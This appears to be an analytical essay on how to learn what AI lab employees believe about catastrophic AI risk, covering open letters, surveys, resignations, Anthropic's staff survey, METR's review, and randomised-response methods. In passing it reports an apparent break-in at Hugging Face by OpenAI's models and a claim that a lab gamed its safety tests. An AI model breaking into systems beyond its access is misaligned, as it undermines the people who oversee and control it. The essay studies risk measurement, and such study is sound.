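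Signers endorsed one claim about risk, that there is a "real risk" of AI development accelerating beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it. Their signatures are therefore decent evidence that they don't dismiss the risk. But the signatures don't show how likely they think it is, because the letter gives no probability and people with very different estimates could agree with it. thezvi, who supports the letter, points out that its wording let people sign without endorsing a particular view of the risk. Readers would have learned more about each signer from a more explicit letter, but fewer people would have signed it.

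Comments from some signers show how widely their views differed. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thought that "the most likely outcomes are good" but that the risk of catastrophe was high enough to take seriously. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't believe the current pace was dangerous yet. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, also of Anthropic, called building AI smarter than humans without knowing how to control it "an insane and suicidal thing to do".

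The burden of preparing for a slowdown is small compared with the harm of a catastrophe, so someone who puts the risk at 1% could sensibly sign the letter. Someone who puts it at 60% might refuse because the letter is too weak. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about extinction, complained that the letter was "softpedaling".

Even from the number of signatures, an outsider can't tell how many people are worried. Suppose that at the example lab, 30% of the 120 worried staff sign a letter and so do 10% of the other 280. The letter gets 36 + 28 = 64 signatures. A lab with only 40 worried staff would also get 64 signatures if 70% of them and 10% of the other 360 signed. To tell these labs apart, an outsider would need to know what share of each group signs, and nobody publishes that.

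### Two early attempts to ask staff directly

Conjecture, a London startup working on AI safety, surveyed its employees in April 2023 and received 23 responses. Conjecture (2023) asked for the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 70%, and it was 80% on a second question that also covered deliberate misuse of AI. Nobody answered below 10% on either question.

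The company acknowledged that it had not specified a time frame and could only guess that its staff were thinking of roughly this century. It also suspected that a public forecast of AGI in 2031 had influenced the answers to another question, about when AGI would arrive. The most popular answers were 2030 and 2035. Researchers who want independent estimates can hide other people's forecasts until respondents have answered.

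The larger problem is that people who thought AI was harmless had little reason to join Conjecture, a small company devoted to making AI safe, so the 70% figure is almost no evidence of what staff at OpenAI or Google think. Conjecture also didn't report how many employees received the survey, so the response rate is unknown.

Gladstone AI, which the US State Department had commissioned to study the security risks of advanced AI, talked privately to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. It published excerpts in March 2024 without naming the speakers or their labs. In *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says*, Perrigo (2024) reports that one person described a lax approach to safety at their lab. Another feared that their lab couldn't contain an AGI, even though the lab expected to build one soon. An expert with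 direct knowledge of one lab's practices believed that the lab was gaming its safety tests.

These conversations provided reasons and details that a signature can't convey. But Gladstone chose whom to talk to and which remarks to print, and readers can't tell how many employees raised a given concern. Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, described the company as a "de-facto clearing house" for researchers who doubted that their organisations would avoid catastrophe. Worried researchers therefore had more reason to contact Gladstone than contented ones did.

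Gladstone also asked technical staff at the labs for their personal estimates of the chance that an AI incident would have global and irreversible effects during 2024. The answers ranged from 4% to 20%, and Gladstone cautioned that they were informal and probably biased. No such incident happened. This counts only slightly against the higher figure, since a year without one had a 96% chance under the lower estimate and an 80% chance under the higher. A reader who had thought both estimates equally credible should now favour the lower one by about 55 to 45. If researchers asked staff the same question every year, the answers would become easier to judge. After ten years without such an incident, the evidence would favour a steady 4% over a steady 20% by about six to one.

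### Auditing the Movchan poll

In October 2026, Movchan Agency published a poll of AI workers. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 82% of respondents had stayed quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky, and 54% had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% said they feared that the industry would blacklist them, and 40% feared losing equity.

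Movchan asked about safety, capability or accuracy concerns, but the article's headline mentions only safety. An engineer who once let an inflated accuracy figure pass in a presentation would count toward the 82%. The question also seems to cover any meeting the respondent ever attended, and most people in most industries have probably kept quiet about a concern at least once. The 82% figure does not measure how likely respondents think a catastrophe is.

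The precision of the 82% figure depends on how many people Movchan polled. With 50 respondents, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points either way, and with 1,000 it would be about 2 points. Both margins assume that Movchan drew respondents at random from all AI workers, and polling more people would not correct a skewed sample.

That makes recruitment more important than sample size. If Movchan bought its respondents from an online survey panel, it mostly reached people who fill in questionnaires for small payments, and few engineers earning half a million dollars a year do that. If it shared a link on social media, people with a grievance were probably the most likely to click. Either way, the result could be far from the true figure for frontier labs, and in the second case it would probably be too high.

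A pollster also has to verify that respondents have the jobs they claim. "AI worker" could mean a DeepMind researcher or a chatbot salesperson. Panels often take people's word for their occupation, and anyone who wants the fee has a reason to claim a job that qualifies. Asking for a work email address would solve this, but it would also identify respondents, so AIWI's anonymous survey relies on controlled recruitment instead.

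The sponsor, Movchan, is a business, and a shocking figure brings it free publicity that a figure of 12% would not have brought. That is a good reason to want the full questionnaire and a description of the sample before repeating the result, though it doesn't mean that Movchan distorted anything.

Mousicos reports that 72% of respondents to the same poll would support a pause on AI capability, while only about 4% of staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had signed the milder *Pacing the Frontier* on its first day. These figures don't contradict each other, since many people agree with letters they never sign, but Movchan may well have polled a very different group from those labs' staff. Many AI workers plausibly keep quiet to protect their careers, but the 82% is not a usable estimate of how many do so at frontier labs.

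### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys of the AI field as a whole are much larger and better documented. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 replied. According to its *FAQ*, AI Impacts asked about the probability of extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, in three slightly different ways. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the version.

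AI Impacts also looked at respondents from industry and academia separately, and the median estimate was at least 5% in both groups. This gives no sign that industry researchers dismiss the danger. But the comparison is coarse, because "industry" includes companies that build nothing near the frontier, and the two medians could both be at least 5% and still differ.

One of AI Impacts' three versions of the question had almost the same wording as Conjecture's first question. Conjecture's staff gave a median of 70%, while AI Impacts' respondents gave 10% at most. Since the wording was so similar, nearly all of the gap must come from who answered.

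Critics object that the wording raises everyone's answers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He argued in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the survey never specified how AI would cause extinction. Both objections have some merit. People who have never considered an outcome may assume it must be plausible if a serious survey asks about it, and those who have no idea how likely it is can comfortably answer 5%.

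Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replies that the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, which gave worried people no special reason to accept. She adds that about 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few can have quit in protest at the extinction questions. She also points out that respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median, 5%, as everyone else. The last point is good evidence that the result didn't come from people already very worried about AI. It doesn't answer Dietterich's objection, because people who have barely thought about a question are the most likely to take a cue from its wording.

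The best evidence for the critics is an experiment by Karger and colleagues (2023). Some respondents saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and were then asked to answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual format. AI Impacts replies that nobody seems to have replicated this, that someone with a tiny number in mind would more naturally enter 0% or 1% than 5%, and that the examples may also have distorted the answers. These replies seem fair, and Grace's group also concedes that experts' forecasts are often inconsistent and shouldn't be treated as reliable. The survey is good evidence that thousands of researchers don't consider extinction absurd, but much weaker evidence that they would put the risk at 5% rather than 1%.

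Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* gives a different impression, based on open-ended answers from nearly 4,000 AI researchers about their concerns. Most were not preoccupied with extinction. The most frequent concern, malicious use, appeared in 10.6% of answers. AI Impacts criticises this survey for its 4% response rate, compared with 15% for its own. But the two results are compatible even without that criticism, since a researcher can put extinction at 5% and still name fraud or misinformation when asked what worries them. Open-ended questions about concerns therefore can't replace asking for a probability.

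### Resignations and the people who stay

A resignation is harder to dismiss than a signature or a survey answer because the employee gives something up. Fortune (2026) counted Coxon's departure as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated exit or mass statement from the frontier labs since 2023. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, and staff there must stay six months before any equity vests, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). At the median pay that Ganz and Koch cite, half a year's equity would be worth roughly $140,000. Someone who didn't believe the warning would have had good reason to stay another two months. Other researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years, and much of their stock had presumably vested, so leaving cost them less.

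The signal has limits even in Coxon's case. Coxon still owns equity in OpenAI, which could gain value if people believe AI is immensely powerful, though a warning that OpenAI is gambling with people's lives is unlikely to raise it. The resignation also drew more than 100 million views, and attention helps anyone who wants to influence policy. Coxon told Axios of never having seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but was worried that competition would force it to cut corners later. The public therefore learned that Coxon sincerely feared what might happen, but didn't learn of a specific failure that anyone could check.

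Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", but did not say how likely that was. No one can infer a probability from the decision to leave either, because one person might resign over a 2% risk that no salary justifies, while another who puts the risk at 30% might stay in the hope of reducing it. Hubinger, for example, backed Coxon's warning and put the risk above 10%, but kept working at Anthropic.

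A resignation can also convey very little. Mrinank Sharma, on leaving Anthropic, warned in a resignation letter that the world was in peril from "a whole series of interconnected crises", not only from AI or bioweapons. Futurism's *Doom and Gloom* called the letter painfully short of specifics. Sharma gave up a job at a frontier lab too, but readers couldn't tell which danger had prompted the decision.

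Employees who stay at the labs may have good reasons to keep quiet, so their silence doesn't mean that they are less worried than those who left. Harris told Perrigo that many of the people who confided in Gladstone expected to lose their influence over important decisions if they went public.

The selection effect of departures builds up over the years. Suppose that one in six worried employees at the example lab resigns each year, that nobody else does, and that 30% of the replacements are worried. In the first year, 20 worried people leave and 6 arrive, so the number falls from 120 to 106. After the second year it is about 94, or 23% of the staff instead of 30%. The lab could then truthfully announce that fewer of its safety staff are worried than two years ago.

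## Staff surveys and interviews in company risk assessments

A lab can also question its own staff and cite their answers as evidence that its models are safe, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Thanks to a detailed review by METR, outsiders know much more about how Anthropic collected the answers than they usually do about internal company surveys.

### Anthropic's survey of 16 staff

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the danger that AI could automate scientific research, including AI research, and so advance technology faster than people can handle. Anthropic rated the risk of such a catastrophe as "very low" because its best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, could not yet do the work. But its automated tests could no longer establish this. On one internal set of research tasks, a score below 0.6 would have ruled out the model matching an entry-level researcher, and Opus 4.6 scored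 0.613. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on asking its staff.

Anthropic asked 16 technical employees whether Opus 4.6 could be a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (the software around a model that helps it carry out long tasks). Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold, which was a probability above 50%.

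METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, explains how Anthropic arrived at "none". Five of the 16 respondents had first given an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic direct-messaged them individually and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic had disclosed the five original answers in the technical document it released with the model, but its risk report gave only the final result.

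One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted the missing response as a negative one. METR thought the accurate result was that one participant had not answered and the other 15 put the chance below 50% after the follow-up. METR dropped this objection from an updated version of its review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

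### METR's objections

METR's most serious criticism of the questionnaire was that its lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 1% had to tick the same box as one who put it at 45%. If all 16 respondents had believed 45%, Anthropic could still have reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold, although a 45% chance of automating entry-level research within three months would hardly support a claim of "very low" risk.

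The wording may also have nudged people towards reassuring answers. Anthropic titled the form "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and began it by saying that the answers would be a main input in deciding whether the model had reached ASL-4, a level at which the company's policy calls for stricter safeguards. Respondents therefore knew which answers would create difficulties for their employer. They could also see what Anthropic expected, because the label above the key question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered the framing a minor issue and accepted that a survey can reasonably mention its purpose.

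METR also rated the selective follow-up as minor. It worried that employees might feel more pressure to give a low-risk answer in a conversation than on a form. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed these five employees hard, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

Even a polite follow-up biases the result if it reaches only people who gave one answer. Suppose that 20 of 100 employees believe a model meets the threshold, and that a tenth of each group answers wrongly because they misread the question. The survey then shows 18 + 8 = 26 people saying yes. If the company contacts only those 26 and clears up every misunderstanding, the count falls to 18. This is closer to the true 20 than 26 is, so Anthropic had a sensible reason to check. But nobody has contacted the two worried people who answered no by mistake, so the result now understates concern. If a third of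 the 18 also back down because a colleague is asking, the count falls to 12. Contacting everyone, or a random sample of both groups, would remove the bias from correcting only one group's mistakes, but not the pressure to back down.

METR also objected to inferring the risk rating from the survey, which asked whether a model could replace a researcher. Even if no model can, AI could speed up progress enormously by doing all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people choose the direction. Unanimous and well-calibrated survey answers would not have ruled this out.

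METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people enter any percentage. It also wanted more respondents, more neutral wording and a description of how long each person had used the model. These changes would help, but none would hide the answers from the company. Anthropic could message the five dissenters because it knew who they were. Deniable answers would have protected them, but would also have kept Anthropic from learning who had misread the question. A company could get most of the benefit of both follow-up and deniability by testing the wording on a few people first and then collecting the real answers anonymously.

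METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. With only the evidence in the risk report, METR would probably have disagreed. The staff survey therefore contributed little to METR's confidence.

### What 16 identical answers can establish

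Suppose that Anthropic had drawn the 16 at random from a large staff and that all of them had said "unlikely" straight away. If a share *p* of the whole staff disagreed, the chance of drawing 16 people who all agreed would be (1 − *p*)<sup>16</sup>. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{16} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/16} \approx 0.17$$

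So up to about 17% of staff could disagree even if the survey shows little sign of it. At the example lab, that would be 67 of the 400 safety-relevant staff. Lowering the bound to 5% takes 59 identical answers, and lowering it to 1% takes 299.

The actual survey was weaker than this. Anthropic chose participants from general research channels and infrastructure roles to make the group more representative, which is reasonable but isn't random selection. In the first round, five of the 16 participants (31%) dissented, and with so few people the 95% interval runs from about 11% to 59%. The follow-up matters much more than METR's "minor" label might suggest, because it turned a result compatible with half the staff disagreeing into a unanimous one, apart from the person who didn't answer.

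A bigger sample would also only reduce uncertainty about what staff think. The 17% is a bound on the share of employees who hold a certain opinion, not on the chance that the model is dangerous. If everyone at the lab has used the same early version of a model for the same few tasks, they may all miss the same ability, and surveying 300 of them would not correct that error.

### Whether staff can judge AI's effect on their own work

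Because of a randomised trial it had published in July 2025, METR doubted that the 16 were well calibrated. In the trial, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI tools. The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

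AI tools are far better now, so the slowdown is out of date. The gap between belief and measurement is still worrying, because skilled people were judging work they had just finished. In its survey, Anthropic asked staff to make a harder judgment by forecasting what a new model could do with three more months of improvements to its tools. METR was especially sceptical of such answers from people who hadn't used the model much.

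The developers in the trial thought AI was more useful than it was. Anthropic employees who made the same mistake would have overstated how close Opus 4.6 was to replacing a researcher. The trial is therefore a reason to trust the survey less, but not to assume that the true risk was higher.

Anthropic (2025) knew about this problem and cited METR's trial when it reported that its staff felt 50% more productive with AI. It had surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers the previous August and interviewed 53 of them. It argued that they may have learned to give AI the tasks that AI does well. It also had some harder evidence than self-reports, since engineers were getting 67% more code changes accepted per day after adopting its coding tool, but no comparable figure exists for judgments about catastrophe.

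### Anthropic's later surveys

Anthropic had already surveyed 18 staff members about its next model, Claude Mythos Preview, by the time METR's review came out, and this time it reported the dissenting answers. One person thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it talked to the respondents, as had happened after the previous survey, but it did not follow up with them.

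That was a clear improvement in reporting, and it makes the two surveys easy to compare. Five of 18 respondents (28%) dissented for Mythos Preview, compared with 5 of 16 (31%) for Opus 4.6 before the follow-up. A reader who saw only the published summaries would have thought that the share of dissenters had risen from zero to more than a quarter, but most of that change came from how Anthropic handled the answers.

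The sample was still tiny. A larger one was clearly feasible, since Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a poll of 130 employees in March 2026. But the survey also mattered less to the decision. Anthropic's main reason was now that it had used Mythos Preview extensively and the model did not seem close to replacing its researchers. One person, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, made this judgment after talking to staff and observing their work. Outsiders can more easily find fault with a questionnaire than with a judgment like this, which Anthropic admitted is hard to explain to them.

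Respondents also estimated their productivity, saying on average that they produced about four times as much with AI as they would have without it. On one reading, this means Anthropic would value having the AI as much as having every technical employee do four hours of work in one, in meetings as well as in coding. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considered that very unlikely. Respondents may have been thinking only of the tasks they use AI for. Anthropic estimated that overall progress had sped up less than twofold, partly because experiments also need computing power.

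Anthropic also followed up on early staff claims that the model had made a major research contribution on its own, and found that the contributions were real but smaller than staff had first thought. It acknowledged that checking only the positive claims introduces some selection bias. Anthropic would need to check reports that the model had contributed nothing in a similar way to find out whether those were wrong too.

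### Interviews by outside assessors

An outside assessor can ask staff follow-up questions without being their employer. METR has used interviews in several of its reviews. For a 2025 pilot, Anthropic gave METR internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with "key employees". According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic during a longer assessment from August to October 2026. It also says METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

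The choice of interviewees can determine the result. Key employees are the right people to explain how a monitoring system works, but they often built it and may not want to criticise it. They are also a poor guide to what the rest of the staff believe. If an assessor drew 15 names at random from the example lab's 400 safety-relevant staff, four or five would typically be worried, and the chance of getting none would be less than 1%. A manager who knows the staff could easily list 15 people who aren't worried. An assessor who wants to report staff opinion therefore needs the full staff list and the right to pick from it.

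An employee who would tell an assessor privately that a safety test was rushed may not say so in front of a company lawyer or the manager who ran the test. The company can have a good reason to send someone along, because the employee might otherwise reveal secrets that the assessor has no right to see. It is safer for a lawyer to brief the employee beforehand and then leave, and disputes about secrets can be settled when the assessor drafts the report. Even then, colleagues may notice who went to the meeting, and a distinctive remark can reveal which of 15 interviewees made it.

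Companies' control over publication has varied between METR's projects. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is unusually frank about its terms of access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and METR let any participant withdraw without public disclosure before approving the use of its non-public information, so readers would not know if a fifth company had started and then withdrawn.

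| METR project | What the company could do | What METR could disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report | Redact sensitive information, or veto the whole review | That it was doing the review, and whether Anthropic had redacted anything |
| Frontier Risk Report | Redact non-public information about itself, or leave silently | Redactions that METR considered highly relevant to its conclusions |
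| Assessment of Anthropic, August to October 2026 | Redact any non-public information | Whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and whether findings depended significantly on it |

Anthropic did not use its veto and made no redactions in the first of these projects. But an unused veto can affect what an assessor writes, and METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions. The participants in the Frontier Risk Report had no right to approve it, though they saw a draft a week before publication.

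Even when the company has no veto, an assessor who hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften criticism. METR admits that its need for good working relationships affected its judgments. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies on safety. This makes it harder to learn what staff think, because a remark like "most of my team thinks this is reckless" is unflattering, hard to prove and easy to dismiss as incidental.

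### The October 2026 dismissals

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company told CBS News that its investigation had confirmed they handled sensitive information outside its procedures and broke "the trust essential to our work" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The information allegedly went to an outside AI safety organisation, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Sinkewicz (2026) in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*. All three had posted regularly about AI safety in the preceding weeks, according to The Straits Times (*OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*, 2026).

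The researchers replied in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate its models' break-in at Hugging Face. He said "talking to METR" was his job, and OpenAI gave him no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Balesni believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety above its near-term interests.

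OpenAI rejected this on 9 October, saying the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but still did not specify what the three had done. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary by three critics of the company, adds details from the researchers' side. Wang said she accidentally opened an executive's email after an IT error left her with access to it, and reported it within minutes. Balesni said he was told that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".

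Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher whose job includes talking to an assessor can still send it a document the company had not cleared, and an employer can enforce a real rule more readily against people who annoy it. OpenAI may have privacy or legal reasons for not publishing its evidence, but without that evidence, outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were fair.

The effect on future interviews doesn't depend much on who is right. The three wrote that OpenAI's communications about their dismissal had chilled its culture of open disagreement about safety. An employee METR invites to an interview next month will know that a colleague who was an official contact for METR lost his job, apparently over how he did that job, and that nobody has published the rule he broke. The cautious response is to stick to approved facts and offer no opinions. A lab could reduce this fear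 by giving interviewees a written list of what they may discuss, which should include their own risk estimates, and by promising in its contract with the assessor not to punish them for discussing anything on the list. Whistleblower law would offer little protection, since it rarely covers a bare estimate given to a private assessor.

### Auditors under the White House accord

Two days before the dismissals, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Koch, one of its four commitments is to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator.

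Such auditors could make staff interviews routine, and an employee attracts less suspicion by attending an annual interview than by contacting METR alone. But the accord is voluntary, and President Trump's description of its commitments as "morally binding" does not make them enforceable. A company that hires its own auditor can choose a lenient one or replace one that proves strict. An auditor might also check only documents and procedures. To learn and report what employees think about the danger, it would have to ask them, choose the respondents itself and publish the distribution of answers without needing the company's approval.

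### Equal-length visits to an inspector

A government inspector could have more authority than a hired auditor. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers how countries could check that others are following agreed rules on AI, and includes interviews with personnel among six largely independent methods. Interviews are relatively simple and have precedents, but Baker and colleagues consider their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how well people hiding a violation can lie. Inspectors can look for inconsistencies between accounts. This works for facts, such as whether a lab ran a required test, but not for risk estimates, because one employee can honestly say 1% and another 20%.

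Interviews also expose the employees who request them. One proposal to prevent this is to have every employee visit the inspector alone for the same length of time. If everyone at the example lab spent 30 minutes with the inspector, managers would learn nothing from who attended or how long they stayed. Even employees with nothing to report would have to stay for the full half hour. The visits would take 200 hours, or about five weeks for one full-time inspector, which would cost little for a company that spends billions on computing.

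The method suits risk estimates particularly well, because an inspector who asks all 400 people the same question can publish the distribution of answers without any single number identifying anyone. Sharing facts is riskier for employees. If the inspector asks the lab about a failed test that only three people knew about, the lab will know that one of those three probably told the inspector, however long everyone's visit was. The visits are also confidential rather than anonymous, since the inspector hears each answer in person, so employees have to trust the inspector.

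Attendance has to be compulsory, because if only 60 of the 400 come, attending would single them out. A lab probably wouldn't volunteer for this, so a law or treaty would have to require it. The lab could still coach people beforehand or ask them afterwards what they had said, and a ban on such questions would be hard to enforce inside a friendly team. Visits would also miss people who had already resigned, unless the inspector invited them too.

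### Testimony under oath

A court or a committee of the US Congress can compel a named person to answer, and a private NDA generally does not excuse a witness from testifying. The oath is meant to deter misreporting. Under the federal perjury statute, a witness who wilfully states something material that the witness "does not believe to be true" faces up to five years in prison. Someone who privately believes the risk is 20% but swears that it is 2% has therefore committed perjury in principle, even though nobody knows the true risk.

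A prosecutor would have to prove what the witness believed. A message to a colleague that read "I'm at 20%" would be some evidence, but the witness could reply that the message was about all AI by 2100 and the testimony was about the company's next model, or that they had since changed their mind. A precise question about the event, time span and conditions would rule out some of these replies. The witness could also say they don't have a number, which is often true and nearly impossible to disprove.

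An oath deters lying, but it does not make candor less risky for the witness or correct motivated beliefs that the witness sincerely holds. A witness at a public hearing gives an estimate under their own name, with their employer watching and perhaps after days of preparation with its lawyers. A closed session would reduce the exposure, though leaks are common. Hearings also have room for only a few witnesses, and the politicians who choose them may want either a frightened former employee or a reassuring executive.

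Investigators who can demand both documents and testimony may learn more from an employee's old messages than from the testimony, because the employee wrote them before anyone had a reason to prepare an answer. But this works best the first time, because staff who expect investigators to read their messages will stop putting risk estimates in them.

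## Randomised answers that protect each respondent

With an oath, an interview or a named survey, somebody learns what a particular employee thinks. Randomised response, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, avoids this by adding chance to each answer, as in the earlier coin-toss example. A researcher who knows the odds can still estimate how many people in the group hold a view.

### Warner's two statements

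Suppose each employee at the example lab gets a form with two statements. Statement A is "I put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 above 10%", and statement B is "I put it at 10% or below". The employee privately tosses two coins and responds to statement B if both land heads, and to statement A otherwise. They write only "yes" or "no", depending on whether that statement is true of them.

The researcher sees a "yes" but not the coins, so the answer could have come from a worried employee who got statement A or an unworried one who got statement B, and neither has to lie.

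To recover the group total, let *p* be the chance of getting statement A (here 0.75) and π the true share of worried staff. Worried people say "yes" when they get A, and the others say "yes" when they get B, so the expected share of "yes" answers, *L*, is

$$L = p\,\pi + (1-p)(1-\pi)$$

Solving for π gives the estimate:

$$\hat\pi = \frac{L + p - 1}{2p - 1}$$

At the example lab, 90 of the 120 worried staff would typically get statement A, and 70 of the other 280 would get statement B. That makes 160 "yes" answers, or 40%, and the formula gives (0.40 + 0.75 − 1) / 0.5 = 30%, which is correct. If *p* were 0.5, the denominator would be zero, because worried and unworried staff would be equally likely to answer "yes" and the answers would contain no information about how many were worried.

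The price of the protection is a less precise estimate. With *n* respondents, its variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\pi) = \frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{n} + \frac{p(1-p)}{n(2p-1)^2}$$

The first term is ordinary sampling error, and the second comes from the coins. If the 400 staff were a random sample from a much larger workforce and everyone answered a direct question honestly, the estimate would have a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of 2.3 percentage points. Warner's method raises it to 4.9. The researcher would need about 4.6 times as many respondents to match the direct question's precision.

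But the 400 are all of the lab's safety-relevant staff. When a researcher surveys everyone, the first term disappears because there is no sampling error. The coins still add noise, so the standard error only falls from 4.9 to 4.3 points. This limit is serious because a lab can't recruit more safety staff just to improve a survey. In a team of 20, the coins alone would cause a standard error of about 19 points, so the researcher couldn't tell whether that team was more worried than the rest of the lab.

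An individual answer still reveals something. Before the survey, a manager who knew that 30% of staff were worried would think any given employee had a 30% probability of being worried. Of the 160 people who said "yes", 90 are worried, so a "yes" raises that probability to 56%. A "no" lowers it to 12.5%. Choosing a different *p* trades privacy against precision. At *p* = 0.9, the standard error for a sample of 400 is 3.0 points, and a "yes" raises the probability to 79%. At *p* = 0.6, a "yes" raises it only to 39%, but the standard error is over 12 points.

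### The crosswise model and hard garbling

*Uncovering a Blind Spot in Sensitive Question Research* (Höglinger and Diekmann, 2017) explains the crosswise model, which needs no coins or dice. Respondents consider two questions together, one sensitive and one harmless, such as whether their mother's birthday is in January or February. They report only whether their answers are the same or different. The researcher doesn't know the birthday, so neither response reveals the sensitive answer.

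About one person in six has a mother born in those two months. A worried employee will therefore answer "different" five times out of six, and an unworried one, one time out of six. The mathematics is the same as Warner's, with "different" in place of "yes" and *p* = 5/6. Researchers like the crosswise model partly because neither answer looks like a confession, so frightened people have no obviously safe answer to choose.

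In hard garbling, the respondent answers a direct question, and the survey software changes a known share *g* of "no" answers to "yes" before recording them. If *Y* is the share of recorded "yes" answers, the estimate is (*Y* − *g*) / (1 − *g*). At the example lab with *g* = 20%, the software would change about 56 of the 280 "no" answers to "yes", so it would record 176 "yes" answers, or 44%. The formula then gives (0.44 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 30%.

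| Method at the example lab | Standard error if the 400 are a sample | Standard error if the 400 are everyone | Suspicion after a "yes" | Suspicion after a "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 2.3 points | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Warner, *p* = 0.75 | 4.9 points | 4.3 points | 56% | 12.5% |
| Crosswise, birthday in January or February | 3.6 points | 2.8 points | 68% ("different") | 8% ("same") |
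| Hard garbling, 20% | 3.1 points | 2.1 points | 68% | 0% |

If a "yes" raises the same suspicion under both methods, hard garbling gives more precise estimates than the crosswise model because it doesn't protect people who say "no". That is fine if only worried employees have something to hide. But on a team where everyone is expected to take extinction seriously, a researcher who thinks the danger is negligible may also want deniability, which hard garbling wouldn't provide.

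The estimate is more precise if the software garbles a fixed number of records instead of drawing lots separately for each one. If it picked 80 of the 400 employees and recorded "yes" for all of them, whatever they had said, the standard error for the whole staff would fall from 2.1 to 1.1 points. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, call this blocked garbling and warn that it protects people less if the data leak. In a small team, anyone who knew that the software had changed exactly one answer could conclude that all but one of the "yes" answers were real.

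### Protecting a numerical estimate

These designs only classify people as above or below 10%. To collect actual numbers, a researcher can ask each employee to add a random number to their estimate and report only the sum. Say each employee draws a slip numbered from 0 to 40, with every number equally likely. Someone whose estimate is 5% and who draws 22 reports 27. The slips average 20, so the researcher subtracts 20 from the average report to get the average estimate.

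The random slips reduce precision only slightly. If the employees' own estimates have a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error of the average for a sample of 400 rises from 0.75 to about 0.95 points. The researcher can also recover the spread of opinion by subtracting the known variance of the slips (140) from the variance of the reports. The spread matters because an average of 5% could mean that everybody believes 5%, or that one person in 20 is certain of disaster and the rest see no danger.

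This method leaves people with extreme views exposed, and they have the most reason to fear being identified. A report of 27 is compatible with any estimate from 0% to 27%, but a report of 115 can only come from somebody at 75% or higher. An employee who believes 90% will always report at least 90, a number nobody below 50% could report.

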